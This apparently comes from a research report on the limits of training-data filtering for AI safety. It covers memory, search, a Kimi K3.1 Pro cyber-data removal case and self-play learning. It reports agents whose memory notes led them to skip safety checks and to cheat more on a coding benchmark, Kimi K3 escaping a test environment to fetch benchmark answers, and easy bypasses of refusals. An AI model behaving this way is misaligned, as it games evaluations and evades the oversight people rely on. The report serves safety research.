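If removed knowledge comes back through the prompt, the main safeguard left inside the model is its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. Several groups have found that search and memory weaken that tendency.

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) reports that search made models more accurate but less likely to refuse, and lowered their safety scores. In Google's Gemma family, from 1 to 27 billion weights, larger models were generally safer, but search lowered safety at every size. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) found that even pages with warnings and safety advice raised compliance with harmful requests, by 25% on average compared with no search. They suspect the cause is the pages' relevance, which is also what makes search useful. In *COMPASS*, Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model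 to block unsafe searches or remove unsafe documents for two models of 7 and 8 billion weights. This lowered the rate of harmful answers in some cases but was only a partial fix.

Accumulated memory has a similar effect, even if nobody intends harm. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a coding agent whose refusal rate fell by 45% over several rounds of learning from its own records. According to *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), this happens partly because stored experience is mostly about completing tasks. A harmless record of how to light a stove can push an agent towards lighting one where it should not.

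Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) report the largest effects in *The Memory Trap*. They gave agents trivial coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied that it didn't need to keep asking, and the agent wrote a note about this. In a new session, the agent faced a simulated high-stakes task, such as a change to a payment, where a quick check or question would have revealed a problem. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the check in under 1% of cases. With notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task.

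Of 599 notes, 93% gave broader permission than the user had, mostly by turning a remark about one chore into a standing rule. But rewording the notes more carefully would not fully solve the problem, since raw transcripts of the same conversations also raised the rate, to between 10% and 60%. In another experiment, agents first repaired software tests that really were out of date. The notes they wrote about these repairs raised Claude Opus 4.8's rate of cheating on a coding benchmark from 29% to 74%. The rate for Claude Fable 5, the strongest model tested, hardly changed (18% to 19%), so the problem may not be permanent. Liang and colleagues designed the high-stakes scenarios to provoke failures and tested mostly Anthropic's models, so the figures are not estimates of how often this happens in ordinary use.

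These results concern dispositions, and filtering out hazardous knowledge would not have prevented them. They still matter for filtering, because a developer may hope that the model will refuse when a search returns information that the filter removed. Both the search and months of harmless notes make refusal less likely.

### Screening what enters and leaves the memory

A developer can check an entry when the agent writes it. In Spark, one program rejects malicious contributions and another rejects those of little value. Tablan and colleagues measured the benefit of Spark's memory but did not test how well the filter for malicious contributions works. The banking agent could write to its memory only after a task had ended and it knew the outcome, which kept confident mistakes out.

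The developer could check each new note for a removed subject with the same sort of classifier that screened the training corpus. That should catch notes that plainly cover the subject, but notes that look harmless are harder to catch. Liang and colleagues point out that a filter for malicious content would find nothing in their agents' notes. They also found that how broadly a note was worded did not reliably predict the agent's behavior, so reading the notes is not enough. In their survey of self-evolving agents, Chen and colleagues describe experiences that are harmless individually but harmful when an agent retrieves them together.

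The alternative is to check at retrieval, when it is clear what the entry will be used for. *ExpGuard* (2026) does this by judging the risk of each retrieved experience before it enters the prompt. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor of this type in two simulated offices, a medical practice and a university registrar. The monitor compares the people and details in the request with those in the retrieved entries, and predicts whether the answer will go wrong, for example by giving one patient another's records. It caught 97.0% of the failures in the medical practice and 98.4% at the registrar.

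It also raised many false alarms. The study reports F1, a score that combines recall R (the share of failures caught) with precision P (the share of alarms that are correct):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R), so P = F1 · R / (2R − F1)

F1 was 0.692 for the medical practice and 0.573 for the registrar, which gives a precision of roughly 54% and 40%, so about half of the alarms were false. This many false alarms is tolerable if the response does little harm, such as dropping the suspect entries, but an agent that keeps working without its memory loses much of the memory's benefit. The monitor looked for problems like leaked records and outdated facts, and this work did not test whether a similar one could recognise pieces of a removed science.

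### Deleting an entry and what came from it

A memory entry is text in a database, so anyone with access can erase it more easily than they could remove information from a neural network. But its content may survive elsewhere, because memory systems keep rewriting what they store. Spark adds a repeated lesson to the existing entry, can merge two similar rules into one, and derives new general entries from groups of related ones. If the bank asks its developer to delete Mistral's rule, the developer can erase the original entry, but its content may remain in a merged rule, in a general entry, or in the notes of another agent that read the store. If the developer has since fine-tuned a model on the logs, the rule may also be in the weights, and only unlearning can remove it from there.

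Al-Tawaha and colleagues give an example of how a derived entry can mislead an agent. An office assistant processed two emails, one promising an employee £15,000 in severance pay and the other promising a second employee £25,000. Its memory summarised them as severance of £15,000 to £25,000 for European staff. When a third employee asked, the assistant promised £20,000, a figure that appears in neither email. Deleting one of the emails would not change the summary, and deleting the summary too would also remove the information from the other email.

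To delete an entry x completely, the system needs to know which entries it built from x, directly or through other entries. It can then erase all of them and rebuild any that also had legitimate sources, using only those sources. This is like retraining a model without the unwanted data, but it takes a tiny fraction of the computation. It works only if the system has kept the original records and the links between entries. Chen and colleagues warn that routine memory maintenance can change who information is attributed to and what the agent may use it for, and such changes would break the links. Neither Tablan and colleagues nor Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested deletion, so the failure described here is an inference from how these stores work, and its frequency is unknown.

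An agent's memory can also lose information that nobody meant to delete. Tablan and colleagues cite an experiment by Zahn and Chana in which compressing an agent's memory lost 60% of the facts and silently dropped limits on the agent's behaviour. Compression could in principle delete a note forbidding the use of some material but keep the material itself.

### Testing the agent together with its memory

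A test at release examines an agent whose memory is empty or nearly empty, but the agent's behaviour can change long afterwards. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes an agent that works reliably for weeks and then gets worse without warning after the system compresses its memory again.

Watching an agent over time is not a sufficient test either. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email assistant on a mailbox from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, violations piled up over the months. They also piled up for an assistant with no memory, because the emails themselves were becoming more sensitive. To separate the two causes, the team kept 40 test requests fixed and ran them on copies of the memory taken every 200 interactions, without letting the tests add to it. They ran each request on the same model with no memory as well, and computed

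q(ℓ) = share of requests that go wrong because of the memory after ℓ interactions

A failure counts only if the answer without memory was safe and the unsafe content can be traced to the memory store. In the simulated offices, q rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 for memory designs that search widely through a long history, but stayed flat, often between 0.1 and 0.2, for a design that favours recent entries. These values are higher than in everyday use because the team picked requests on which at least one design had already failed, though randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend. Shuffling the order of the interactions did not remove the rise, so the amount of stored content seems to be the main cause.

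The same method would work for removed knowledge. Every few weeks, a developer could test the whole agent, with its search tool and notes, on the proxy questions for a filtered subject, and test the model with an empty memory on the same questions. If the agent's score rises while the model's score with an empty memory stays near chance, the knowledge has come back through the memory. Only whoever runs the agent can do this test, since nobody else has its notes.

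### A knowledge base for trusted users

Providers can also benefit from a model's ability to use text that was never in its training data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest opening a separate database of dual-use material to trusted users of a filtered model. The provider could withdraw access at any time or correct a document without retraining the model.

The banking experiment suggests that the mechanism works, since both models improved once they could search a store that another model had built. Spark also keeps separate areas of memory with their own access rules, which is the kind of separation a provider would need. Performance might still disappoint specialists. If models solve only about 40% of banking tasks with the right documents in the prompt, a database may be a poor substitute for having learned virology.

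The provider would also have to close other channels. A general web search would let any user's agent find the public part of the same material, so untrusted users would need a restricted search as well. Memory is a less obvious channel. If an agent takes notes while helping a vetted virologist and later uses them to help somebody else, that person in effect gains access to the database too. Something similar happened in simulations by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, where assistants passed internal company figures to outsiders because the figures were in their memory. Trusted sessions therefore need a separate memory.

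All of this depends on the provider deciding what goes into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues describe the same property as a limitation for open-weight models, because whoever downloads the weights makes that decision instead. They can attach any database, with no login to restrict them. The developer could keep its own collection private, but that protects only material that isn't available elsewhere. If the material is in published papers, users can assemble their own collection.

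## Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing cyber data from text and from practice tasks

Reinforcement learning (RL) changes an agent's weights through practice, whereas writing notes does not. In October 2026 Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, extended data filtering to RL by removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's practice tasks as well as its training text before releasing the weights. The model still solved 81.0% of the tasks in Moonshot's hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a twin model trained without the removal.

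### What Moonshot removed, and from which stages

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, the open-weight model the company released in July 2026. The main addition was much more RL, run jointly over "hundreds of downstream domains" such as coding, 3D modelling and financial research. As the amount of RL increased, the model steadily improved at finding security flaws and writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to take control of other software.

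*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), a summary of the company's post, reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security content scattered through its general mid-training data and to a set of security tasks in the RL mix. Maier thinks nobody trained the model to hack on purpose, and that it gained the skill through broad training on code. For the open release, Moonshot removed the security material at both stages. *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the company kept the ordinary tasks of writing and debugging programs. Moonshot says the model stayed strong at ordinary programming.

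Some press accounts make the removal sound wider than it was. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) mentions the "training corpus", which could mean all the text the model was ever trained on. But K3.1 Pro started from K3, as *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) also reports, and K3 had finished pretraining months earlier. The removal therefore did not affect pretraining, and whatever K3 had learned about security from that much larger body of text stayed in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* filtered pretraining and mid-training data, but its models had no RL, so the two experiments overlap only in mid-training.

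### What Kimi K3 could already do

Moonshot published K3's weights and code but not its datasets, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, so outsiders cannot count the security texts in its pretraining data. They can still test the model's abilities, as the British institute AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), did in July for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

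One of their tests, ExploitBench, covers 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Models earn credit for partial progress, from reproducing a crash up to arbitrary code execution, which means making the target run any code the attacker chooses. K3 scored 32%, and the strongest earlier open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 24%. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the leading US models averaged 76.2%. K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20.

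UK AISI and CAISI also had K3 attack a simulated company network, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so the institutes conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it access.

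The security company Irregular, in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, found K3 much more dependable over long sessions than earlier open-weight models. K3 kept track of an attack's progress, read the output of its tools correctly and recovered when an approach failed. Those habits are useful in almost any long computer task. So K3.1 Pro's starting point already had much of the skill that Moonshot wanted to limit. We can't tell from these tests how much of it came from pretraining, since the K3 that the institutes tested had also been through its own mid-training and RL.

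### Two more failures

Moonshot's test, xdev-bench-hard, uses real, recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, the Node.js software for running web servers and the Exim mail server. For each task the model receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint. It must write an exploit that runs arbitrary code in an isolated environment with the usual protections switched on, and prove that it worked by retrieving a hidden string. A task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, and Antipov notes that there is no strict limit on time or on how much text the model may produce.

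Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives four scores on this test:

| Model | Tasks solved | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, released version | 81.0% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, twin without the removal | 90.5% | 9.5% |

Removing the security data lowered the success rate by about a tenth, which doubled the failure rate. The failure rate is the more relevant figure for somebody who needs one particular exploit, but the released model still succeeds about four times out of five under these conditions.

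The test also appears to be very small. All four scores are multiples of 1/21 (7/21, 17/21, 18/21 and 19/21), so it probably has 21 tasks, or a multiple such as 42. If it has 21, the twin failed two tasks and the released model failed four, so the measured effect of the removal is a difference of two tasks. If the removal had no effect and exactly two tasks came out differently by luck, both would favour the twin one time in four. The removal probably did have some effect, because taking away relevant practice ought to make a model worse, but the test is too small to measure that effect reliably.

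By the same count, Moonshot's additional training took K3 from 7 solved tasks to 19, and removing the cyber data cut that gain from 12 tasks to 10. Moonshot removed the text and the practice tasks together, so nobody can tell which removal mattered. Separating their effects would require two more models, one filtered only in mid-training and one only in RL.

The model had the source code, a hint, and a program already known to contain a flaw, so its 81% success rate does not mean that it could break into eight out of ten programs. Results also depend heavily on the test. K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on a third of Moonshot's tasks but on none of the 41 in ExploitBench.

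### The frontier as a yardstick

Moonshot says it doesn't want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", but it did not try to make the model harmless. It says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also argues that open models help defenders, for instance by letting an organisation check old software that rarely gets a security review, and that such abilities should spread gradually.

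By this standard, the removal had some effect. On Moonshot's figures, the twin would have been better at writing exploits than DeepSeek's open model, and the released version is worse, though probably by a single task. Maier takes the argument seriously but objects that the crucial comparison is with closed models on an internal test, which nobody outside the company can check. He also considers 81% high for a model that anyone will be able to download.

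A more basic problem is that the standard is relative. If closed models improve, a developer can release a more dangerous open model every few months without ever extending the frontier. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an AISI estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. AISI warns against complacency despite the gap, because stronger open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse."

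Moonshot's standard also compares open and closed models without accounting for access. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards of the closed US models to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on, and the companies can monitor accounts and close them. Developers of open models have no such control. An open model may therefore be more useful to an attacker than a somewhat more skilled closed one.

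The argument from defenders is stronger for some skills than for others. A team that maintains old software mainly needs to find and repair flaws. A working exploit can help prove that a flaw is serious, so defenders sometimes want one, but they can fix most flaws without it. Moonshot's test gives the model a hint and measures how well it builds the exploit, which is the part attackers need most. A developer who wanted to favour defenders could report the ability to find and repair flaws separately and try to keep it high.

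Chinese regulation may also have influenced Moonshot, though this is unclear. In the week before the announcement, the Chinese government proposed export controls that would ban exporting AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools that search for vulnerabilities. The draft was still open for comment.

### The released weights

Moonshot released the model's weights, as it had promised. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that they were on Hugging Face under Moonshot AI's own licence.

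A few days later, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine of the research group FAR.AI, 2026) found that the model almost always refuses a direct request for help with an attack, but that its refusals are easy to bypass. This makes the data removal more important, but the paper tested refusal training and doesn't show whether the removal worked.

No published test seems to have measured how long the removal lasts under further training. Antipov raises the question and notes that Moonshot offered no evidence of its own. As with Evo 2, outsiders can't measure how much training it would take to fully undo the removal, because only Moonshot has the unfiltered version of the model for comparison.

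The model's size gives some protection for now, because its weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, which is too much for any home computer. Just holding the uncompressed weights takes about 70 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which would cost $280 an hour at the protein study's assumed price of $4 per chip per hour. That would put off a hobbyist, but it is a minor expense for a company or a well-funded criminal group. Size would protect the unfiltered twin equally, so it doesn't strengthen the case for filtering.

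### Practice tasks as training data

In RL, a developer curates the training data indirectly, by designing the environments. The aim of training can be written as

J(θ) = Σₖ wₖ · E[R(τ)]

Training adjusts the weights θ to maximize J. The index k runs over families of tasks, such as web programming or financial analysis, and wₖ is each family's share of practice. τ is one attempt at a task from the family, R(τ) is its score, and E is the average over many attempts. Moonshot's removal amounts to setting wₖ to zero for the security family. The other terms still depend on the tasks, scoring rules, order and tools the developer chooses, and each choice can reintroduce security skill.

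The choice of tasks depends on how they are labeled, and some are hard to label. A task that asks the model to write an exploit is clearly a security task. A task that asks it to find out why a program crashes on an oddly formed file could be labeled security or debugging, since many such crashes are security flaws. A strict developer would drop it and lose good debugging practice. Moonshot kept debugging tasks, and most developers of coding agents would probably do the same.

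Scoring rules usually reward a result, however the model reached it. If a model can reach the correct answers by getting round the limits of its test environment, a rule that checks only the answer will reward that too, apart from any effect on the model's dispositions. This can happen even when training includes no security tasks. In August, as Constantin recalls, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment during an evaluation and looked up a benchmark's answers online. The same behaviour during training would have earned a high score and become more likely, unless somebody had noticed. Moonshot says it built a shared platform for checking the quality of its environments. It presents this as a way to get reliable returns from computing power, but such checks could also help with safety.

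The order of tasks, or curriculum, matters because a model learns little from a task it never solves. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, nearly all its attempts score zero, and training has almost nothing to reinforce. Developers therefore start with easier tasks and move to harder ones as the model improves. When a developer leaves out a family of tasks, general coding can serve as the easier practice for that family. If every task in Moonshot's test were equally hard and the three attempts at each were independent, the chance of solving a task would be 1 − (1 − p)³, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. This gives a p of about 43% for the released K3.1 Pro and about 13% for K3. K3.1 Pro therefore already succeeds often enough to learn from practice on security tasks, even though Moonshot had removed those tasks from its training.

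A model can only practise with the tools in its training environments. If no environment contains a debugger, a program for watching other software run step by step, the model won't learn to use one well. But withholding such tools also hinders ordinary programming, since programmers need most of them. The restriction is easy to reverse too, because whoever runs the finished agent chooses its tools, and a model that has practised with many tools can usually learn a new one from its documentation.

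### Why the skill can outlast its tasks

Writing an exploit requires reading unfamiliar code, working out why a program fails, and staying on track through a long task when several approaches don't work. It also requires some knowledge specific to attacks. Only that knowledge has to come from security tasks or texts, since ordinary programming trains the other skills.

A toy calculation shows what follows. Suppose an exploit needs four parts, the model manages each with a probability of 70%, and it must get all of them right:

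0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 24%

Now let general coding practice raise the three shared parts to 95%, and leave the specific one alone:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.7 ≈ 60%

Adding the security tasks also raises the last part to 95%, and the total to about 81%. In this example, a developer who excludes every security task prevents only the last increase, from 60% to 81%, and still ends up with a model two and a half times as good at exploits as before. The numbers are invented, and real skills don't divide into four independent parts, but the result resembles Moonshot's, where the filtered model kept most of the improvement over K3.

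Some outside evidence shows the shared parts improving. Agent Arena, a ranking based on more than 17,500 real user sessions, includes a measure of how reliably a model runs commands on a computer. 问舟 reports that K3 scored 4.5% below the average model on this measure and K3.1 Pro scored 7.9% above it, the best of any open model. Moonshot showcases a long project in which K3.1 Pro built a simulation of a walking human. Over 167 rounds, it diagnosed failed runs and improved the simulated figure from collapsing within seconds to walking for 11.2 seconds. The project is unrelated to security but requires much the same persistence and diagnosis that Irregular had singled out in K3's attacks.

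The released model's score could also have causes other than transfer between tasks. K3 may have learned the attack-specific part in pretraining, with later practice only making it usable, or Moonshot's filter may have missed a lot of security material. Moonshot's comparison doesn't separate these explanations from transfer. A cleaner experiment would train copies of one base model, each on a single family of tasks, test each on security, and then repeat this with a base pretrained without any security material.

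Even a developer with plenty of computing power would find it hard to trace the skill to its sources in a full training mix. It could leave out one family at a time and see whether the security score falls, but that takes a separate training run for each of several hundred families. If two families teach the same part of the skill, leaving out either one changes nothing, and the developer would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Testing every pair among 200 families to catch such overlaps would take 19,900 runs.

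Testing the model on security tasks during training and responding when the score rises takes far fewer resources. Moonshot evidently did some of this, since it noticed that the skill grew with the amount of post-training. But the available responses, such as stopping early or cutting back on coding practice, would also sacrifice the improvement in coding that the company wanted. Removing the security tasks meant giving up less, which may be why Moonshot did it.

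### Facts and skills

Filtering worked much better on biology in *Deep Ignorance*, where it kept the model close to chance on the cloze test. Part of the difference is that O'Brien and colleagues removed the biology data before their models had learned any biology, while Moonshot started from a model already trained on whatever cyber data its pretraining contained. Filtering K3's pretraining data as well might have had a larger effect. Even so, there are reasons to expect a skill to be harder to remove than a body of facts.

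A fact appears in a limited number of texts. Nobody can work out from general reading which of two similar proteins a particular virus uses, so a model that never sees the texts that mention it can only guess. Those texts contain technical terms, which is why a list of about 6,000 terms could find nearly all of them. Debugging, however, has no vocabulary of its own, and a model can learn it from almost any collection of programs. A filter that removed all programs would remove the model's ability to code.

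Software also lets a model check its own work. A program runs or fails, usually within seconds, and the error message gives a clue to the cause. A model can therefore improve by trial and error, without text that explains the answer, much as game-playing systems have learned without human examples. In biology, feedback comes this quickly only where a computer can simulate the result or a database already contains it.

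Some of the information an agent needs also comes with the task, where training filters can't remove it. To attack a program, an agent has to understand that program, and most of what it needs to know is in the source code. Moonshot's test supplied the code and a hint, so it was closer to the open-book test in *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering made little difference, than to the closed-book one. If most of the relevant facts were already in the prompt and the test mainly measured how well the model could use them, we would expect removing the data to have only a small effect, as Moonshot found.

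How well removal works depends more on the kind of ability than on whether the subject is biology or cybersecurity. Removing facts works about as well in cybersecurity as in biology. When the Safin team tested their removable experts on multiple-choice questions, the removal survived further training almost equally well in both subjects. Biology also involves skills, such as planning an experiment or spotting why one failed, that overlap with those used in the rest of science. The filtered protein models may have the same problem, since further training on harmless proteins alone restored part of what the largest one had lost.

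The choice of test can therefore make a filter look far more effective than it is. If Moonshot had measured its data removal with a quiz on security terms, the filtered model might well have scored near chance, even though it would still have written working exploits for most of the programs in the company's test.

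## AlphaGo Zero and its successors: learning without human examples

Programs that play Go and chess show that a system can master a subject without any text about it. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016, studied human games before improving by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), used no human games. According to Nautilus, it started with only the rules and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete* reports that it then won every game against the version that had beaten Lee. Because AlphaGo Zero's training data contained no human Go records, filtering them out would not have affected what it learned.

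### How self-play works

DeepMind soon applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a neural network that takes a position s and returns two things. One is p, a probability for each possible move, and the other is v, a forecast of the result between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win). The weights start as random numbers, so the first games are nonsense. Training then repeats four steps:

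1. In each position, the program follows 800 simulated lines of play, using p to choose moves worth trying and v to judge where they lead.
2. The search produces new move probabilities, π, according to how often it tried each move. The program draws its next move from π, and does this for both sides.
3. When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
4. Training adjusts the weights θ so that p moves closer to π and v closer to z.

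The quantity that training reduces is

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small.

The program improves because the search looks further ahead than the network can alone, so π is usually a better guide than p. Once the network has learned what the search found, the next search starts from better suggestions. The result z ties training to actual outcomes, because the rules determine who won. The opponent is always about as strong as the player, so the program never practises on tasks far too hard for it.

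To learn chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours, spending about 40 milliseconds on each move. A person playing one game an hour without sleeping would need about 5,000 years to play that many. Google used 5,000 of its own AI chips to generate the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. After four hours AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, and in a 100-game match it won 28 games and drew the rest.

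Generating those games took about 45,000 chip-hours, whereas Maiwald and colleagues needed at most 20 to restore the viral ability of their largest protein model. The comparison is loose because the chips and tasks are very different. Still, rediscovering a subject from nothing probably takes far more compute than relearning it from ready-made examples, so a filter that forces someone to rediscover it raises the compute required.

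### Openings, old and new

Joseki are standard sequences of moves in the corners of the Go board. According to The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught*, AlphaGo Zero found the joseki that human players learn, and later preferred several it had invented. A DeepMind spokesperson told Scientific American that these variants were previously unknown.

AlphaZero did much the same in chess. Silver and colleagues found that during training it discovered and often played all 12 of the most common human openings, each of which appears more than 100,000 times in an online database.

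A system that teaches itself may learn skills in a different order than people do. Human beginners learn early about ladders, in which one player chases the other's stones across the board, but AlphaGo Zero was slow to understand them. The Economist attributes this to the program's inability to extrapolate. A developer who tests only the basics of a removed subject could therefore miss its return, because the system may relearn advanced parts before some basic ones.

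### How chess concepts appeared in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) saved copies of the network throughout a million training steps. For each copy, they trained a simple formula to predict a human chess concept, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen, from the activity of one layer. If the formula works on new positions, the layer contains information related to the concept. For most concepts, they scored the predictions with r², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a formula that always guesses the average.

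Many concepts became much easier to predict from around step 32,000, including Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, which combines dozens of ideas written down by human experts. From step 64,000 on, the formula predicted this evaluation with an r² above 0.75 from the network's tenth layer onwards. McGrath and colleagues also tracked which concepts best explained AlphaZero's own forecasts of the result. The value of the pieces came first, at about step 16,000, and king safety and piece mobility mattered later. The relative values of the pieces settled close to those in chess books.

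Opening theory followed between steps 25,000 and 60,000. To compare this with human history, McGrath and colleagues measured how widely the choice of first move was spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of move i, and H is in bits. AlphaZero's untrained network treats all 20 legal first moves as equal, which gives 4.32 bits. Three training runs ended between 2.76 and 3.02 bits, as the network discarded bad moves. In recorded human games, H rose from 0.33 bits before 1800, when nearly everybody opened with the king's pawn, to 1.87 bits at the end of the twentieth century, as players slowly added other good first moves.

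The study also compared training runs that differed only in their random starting weights. In one position from the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, two of four runs settled on the Berlin defence, with probabilities of 93% and 89%. The other two preferred the traditional pawn move, with probabilities of 89% and 86%. Chess theory regards the two replies as about equally good. Human experts had long underrated the Berlin defence until the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author of the study, promoted it.

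These methods can't establish that AlphaZero uses the human concepts, because a layer may contain only something correlated with them. Some concepts, mostly about pawns, were hard to predict at any stage. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) also found features in AlphaZero's games that are missing from human ones, and four leading grandmasters in the study learned from positions that illustrate them.

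### Three conditions, and which fields meet them

Silver and colleagues list all the knowledge of the games that they gave AlphaZero. Apart from a few details of how the network represents the board, this was only the rules, which the program used to work out the position after each move, recognise the end of a game and score it. AlphaZero therefore had an exact simulator and an unambiguous result for each game, and its computing power let it play many games quickly. The table gives rough judgements of how well other fields meet these three conditions.

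| Field | Exact simulator | Clear result | Cheap trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go and chess | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Formal mathematics | Yes, a program that checks proofs | Yes | Yes |
| Programming | Yes, the computer itself | Mostly, though tests miss some faults | Yes |
| Laboratory biology | Only for some parts | Sometimes | No |
| Drug development | No | Yes, but late | No |
| History | No | Only from records | No |

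In fields near the top of the table, filtering texts can only delay a system that has the simulator and enough computing power. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, kept most of its hacking skill after Moonshot removed the security texts and tasks. In such fields, developers have to control which simulators and scoring rules the system practises with. Near the bottom, a system has little to learn from except what people have written, so filtering should work much better.

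An agent that practices in one simulator doesn't automatically learn another subject. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, although the same algorithm can learn both. Language models differ because they already have broad knowledge from pretraining when they start to practice.

### A language model that sets its own tasks

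The Chinese company DeepSeek brought the name "Zero" to language models with DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025), a pretrained model that went straight into reinforcement learning without first imitating worked solutions by people or other models. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, point out that this method still depends on people to collect questions and correct answers. Their system removes that dependence by having one language model both write and solve the tasks.

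Each task consists of a small Python program, an input and the resulting output, and the model has to work out one part from the others. It may have to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that matches several examples. Running the code shows whether the answer is right. A proposed task counts only if the program runs without errors, gives the same output twice, and avoids a list of forbidden software packages that could damage the computer. The developers therefore still screen what the model trains on, but after the model has written it, and the list protects the computer without limiting what the model learns.

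The model earns a reward for proposing tasks at the right level:

r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 otherwise

The reward for a task is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed. A task that the model always or never solves gets no reward. The reward is highest for tasks that the model only just manages, although Zhao and colleagues say that it favours moderate difficulty. A task solved in one attempt out of eight gets 0.875, compared with 0.5 for a task solved half the time.

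The only example they supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged. The table shows the average of the models' scores on standard coding and mathematics tests before and after self-play.

| Pretrained model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
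| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems. Most of its gain was in mathematics, where its score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though every practice task was about code. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to limit what a model can do by choosing its practice tasks.

The same table also shows how much the pretrained model matters. Llama has more parameters than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but it gained less than a third as much from the same procedure and ended far behind. It also occasionally wrote worrying passages in its reasoning, which Zhao and colleagues call an "uh-oh moment". "Zero data" describes only the second stage of training, and what the models had learned from human text largely determined how well they could perform after it.

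### Self-play from random weights

The strongest comparable work of 2026, *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues), also does without a pretrained model. It trains two networks from random weights. The generator writes short programs in a minimal language that can in principle express any computation. A simulated machine runs the programs, and the learner trains to predict their output.

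The difficulty is deciding which programs are worth writing. The team rewards a program if training on its output would move the learner's weights in the direction they have recently been moving. Output the learner has already mastered would hardly change the weights, and random noise would change them in unrelated directions, so programs that produce either get little reward. The team first considered rewarding output that is hard to predict, but that would have rewarded noise, which teaches nothing.

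They then tested the learner on real text, images, speech, music and DNA, none of which it had trained on. Its error fell steadily as the computing for self-play increased, following a curve of the form

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

where C is the computing, E is a floor that more computing can't lower, and A and α are constants fitted to each kind of data. From examples in the prompt alone, the learner could also reverse strings and look up stored items almost perfectly. The generator had found programs that output the Fibonacci numbers by round 512 of training, while 164 million randomly drawn programs included none.

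Cowsik and colleagues explain the result by splitting what a model can learn into two parts:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

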